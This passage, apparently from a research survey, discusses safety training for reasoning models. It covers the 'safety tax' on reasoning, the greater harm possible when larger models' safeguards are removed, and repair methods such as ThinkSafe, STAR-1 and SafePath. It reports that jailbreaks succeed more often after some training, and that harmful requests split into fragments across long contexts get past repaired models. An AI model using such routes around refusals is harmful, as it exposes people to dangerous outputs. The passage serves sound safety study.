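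In the tests, accuracy rose with model size, and removing the safeguards greatly increased compliance, especially in the larger models. The widening gap is therefore mainly a warning that larger models could do more harm once their safeguards are removed. It doesn't show that their safety is shallower, and TamperBench's few results on larger models don't settle that either. Qwen3-32B was slightly more harmful than Qwen3-8B under one attack and slightly less harmful under another.

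None of the models in the chemistry tests was a reasoning model, but the same logic applies to reasoning models. RL that makes a model better at science or hacking increases what an attacker gains by removing its refusals, so it widens the safety gap unless it also makes the refusals harder to remove.

### The safety tax

Safety training can make a reasoning model worse at reasoning. Researchers call this the safety tax, after a 2025 paper by Tiansheng Huang and others. This loss gives developers a reason to keep safety a small share of training, so it matters whether the loss is avoidable.

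*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) fine-tuned three small models on safety responses written by another model. All three became worse at grade-school math, and jailbreaks succeeded more often. Training only on simple refusals made jailbreaks less successful against two of the three models, but the loss in math was about the same.

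One reply is that the examples should come from the model itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method in which a reasoning model writes its own safety data. Data from another model family could improve safety but consistently damaged reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests when trained on safety data from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Zhao and colleagues also got better results from a model's own data, though they measured safety.

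The reasoning in the safety examples also seems to matter. ThinkSafe found that removing it raised the harmfulness of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 19.1% to 33.7% and lowered its reasoning score from 67.6% to 64.1%. Training a reasoning model to answer without reasoning may weaken a habit it needs for other tasks. The smallest Qwen3 model became slightly safer without the safety reasoning, but it also got worse at reasoning.

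Another reply is to limit how far the weights move. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tried to restore the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small model built for math and coding. Its method makes random changes to the weights, keeps moving toward those that earn more reward, and pulls the weights back toward their starting values. The researchers compared it with the same method without that pull and with GRPO. They tested each version on 200 harmful prompts with eight responses per prompt:

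| VibeThinker-3B | Training prompts | Unsafe responses | Math score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | – | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Random changes with the pull | 30 | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Random changes without the pull | 30 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The version with the pull became safer with almost no loss in math, while the GRPO version lost five points in math with no clear gain in safety. The safer version ended up close to the 10.5% unsafe rate of Qwen2.5-3B, the model VibeThinker came from, as one might expect if reasoning training had masked earlier safety behavior. But each method had only one training run, and the same judge model scored responses in both training and testing. The GRPO run also used different data and a different number of responses, so the method may not be the reason it failed.

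The safety tax seen when developers add safety training to a finished model may be avoidable if they mix safety data into the main training instead. While designing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier model on 100,000 reasoning examples, both alone and with up to 100,000 safety examples added. The safety data barely changed the score on a math benchmark, from 74.6 to 74.2. A coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7, but scores for chat and following instructions rose, and so did the average over nine benchmarks. In Olmo 3.1, both safety and math improved during the longer RL run.

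Repairs can also look more complete than they are. STAR-1 fine-tunes a reasoning model on just 1,000 carefully chosen safety examples, which raised a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's average safety rate from 45.4% to 93.3%. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the same approach on harmful requests split into fragments across a long text. The repaired model responded safely every time it only had to find a harmful request stated directly, but 45% of its responses were unsafe when it had to infer the request by combining fragments. A model repaired with a second method, SafePath, also learned to refuse direct requests, but 18% of its responses were unsafe when it had to infer them.
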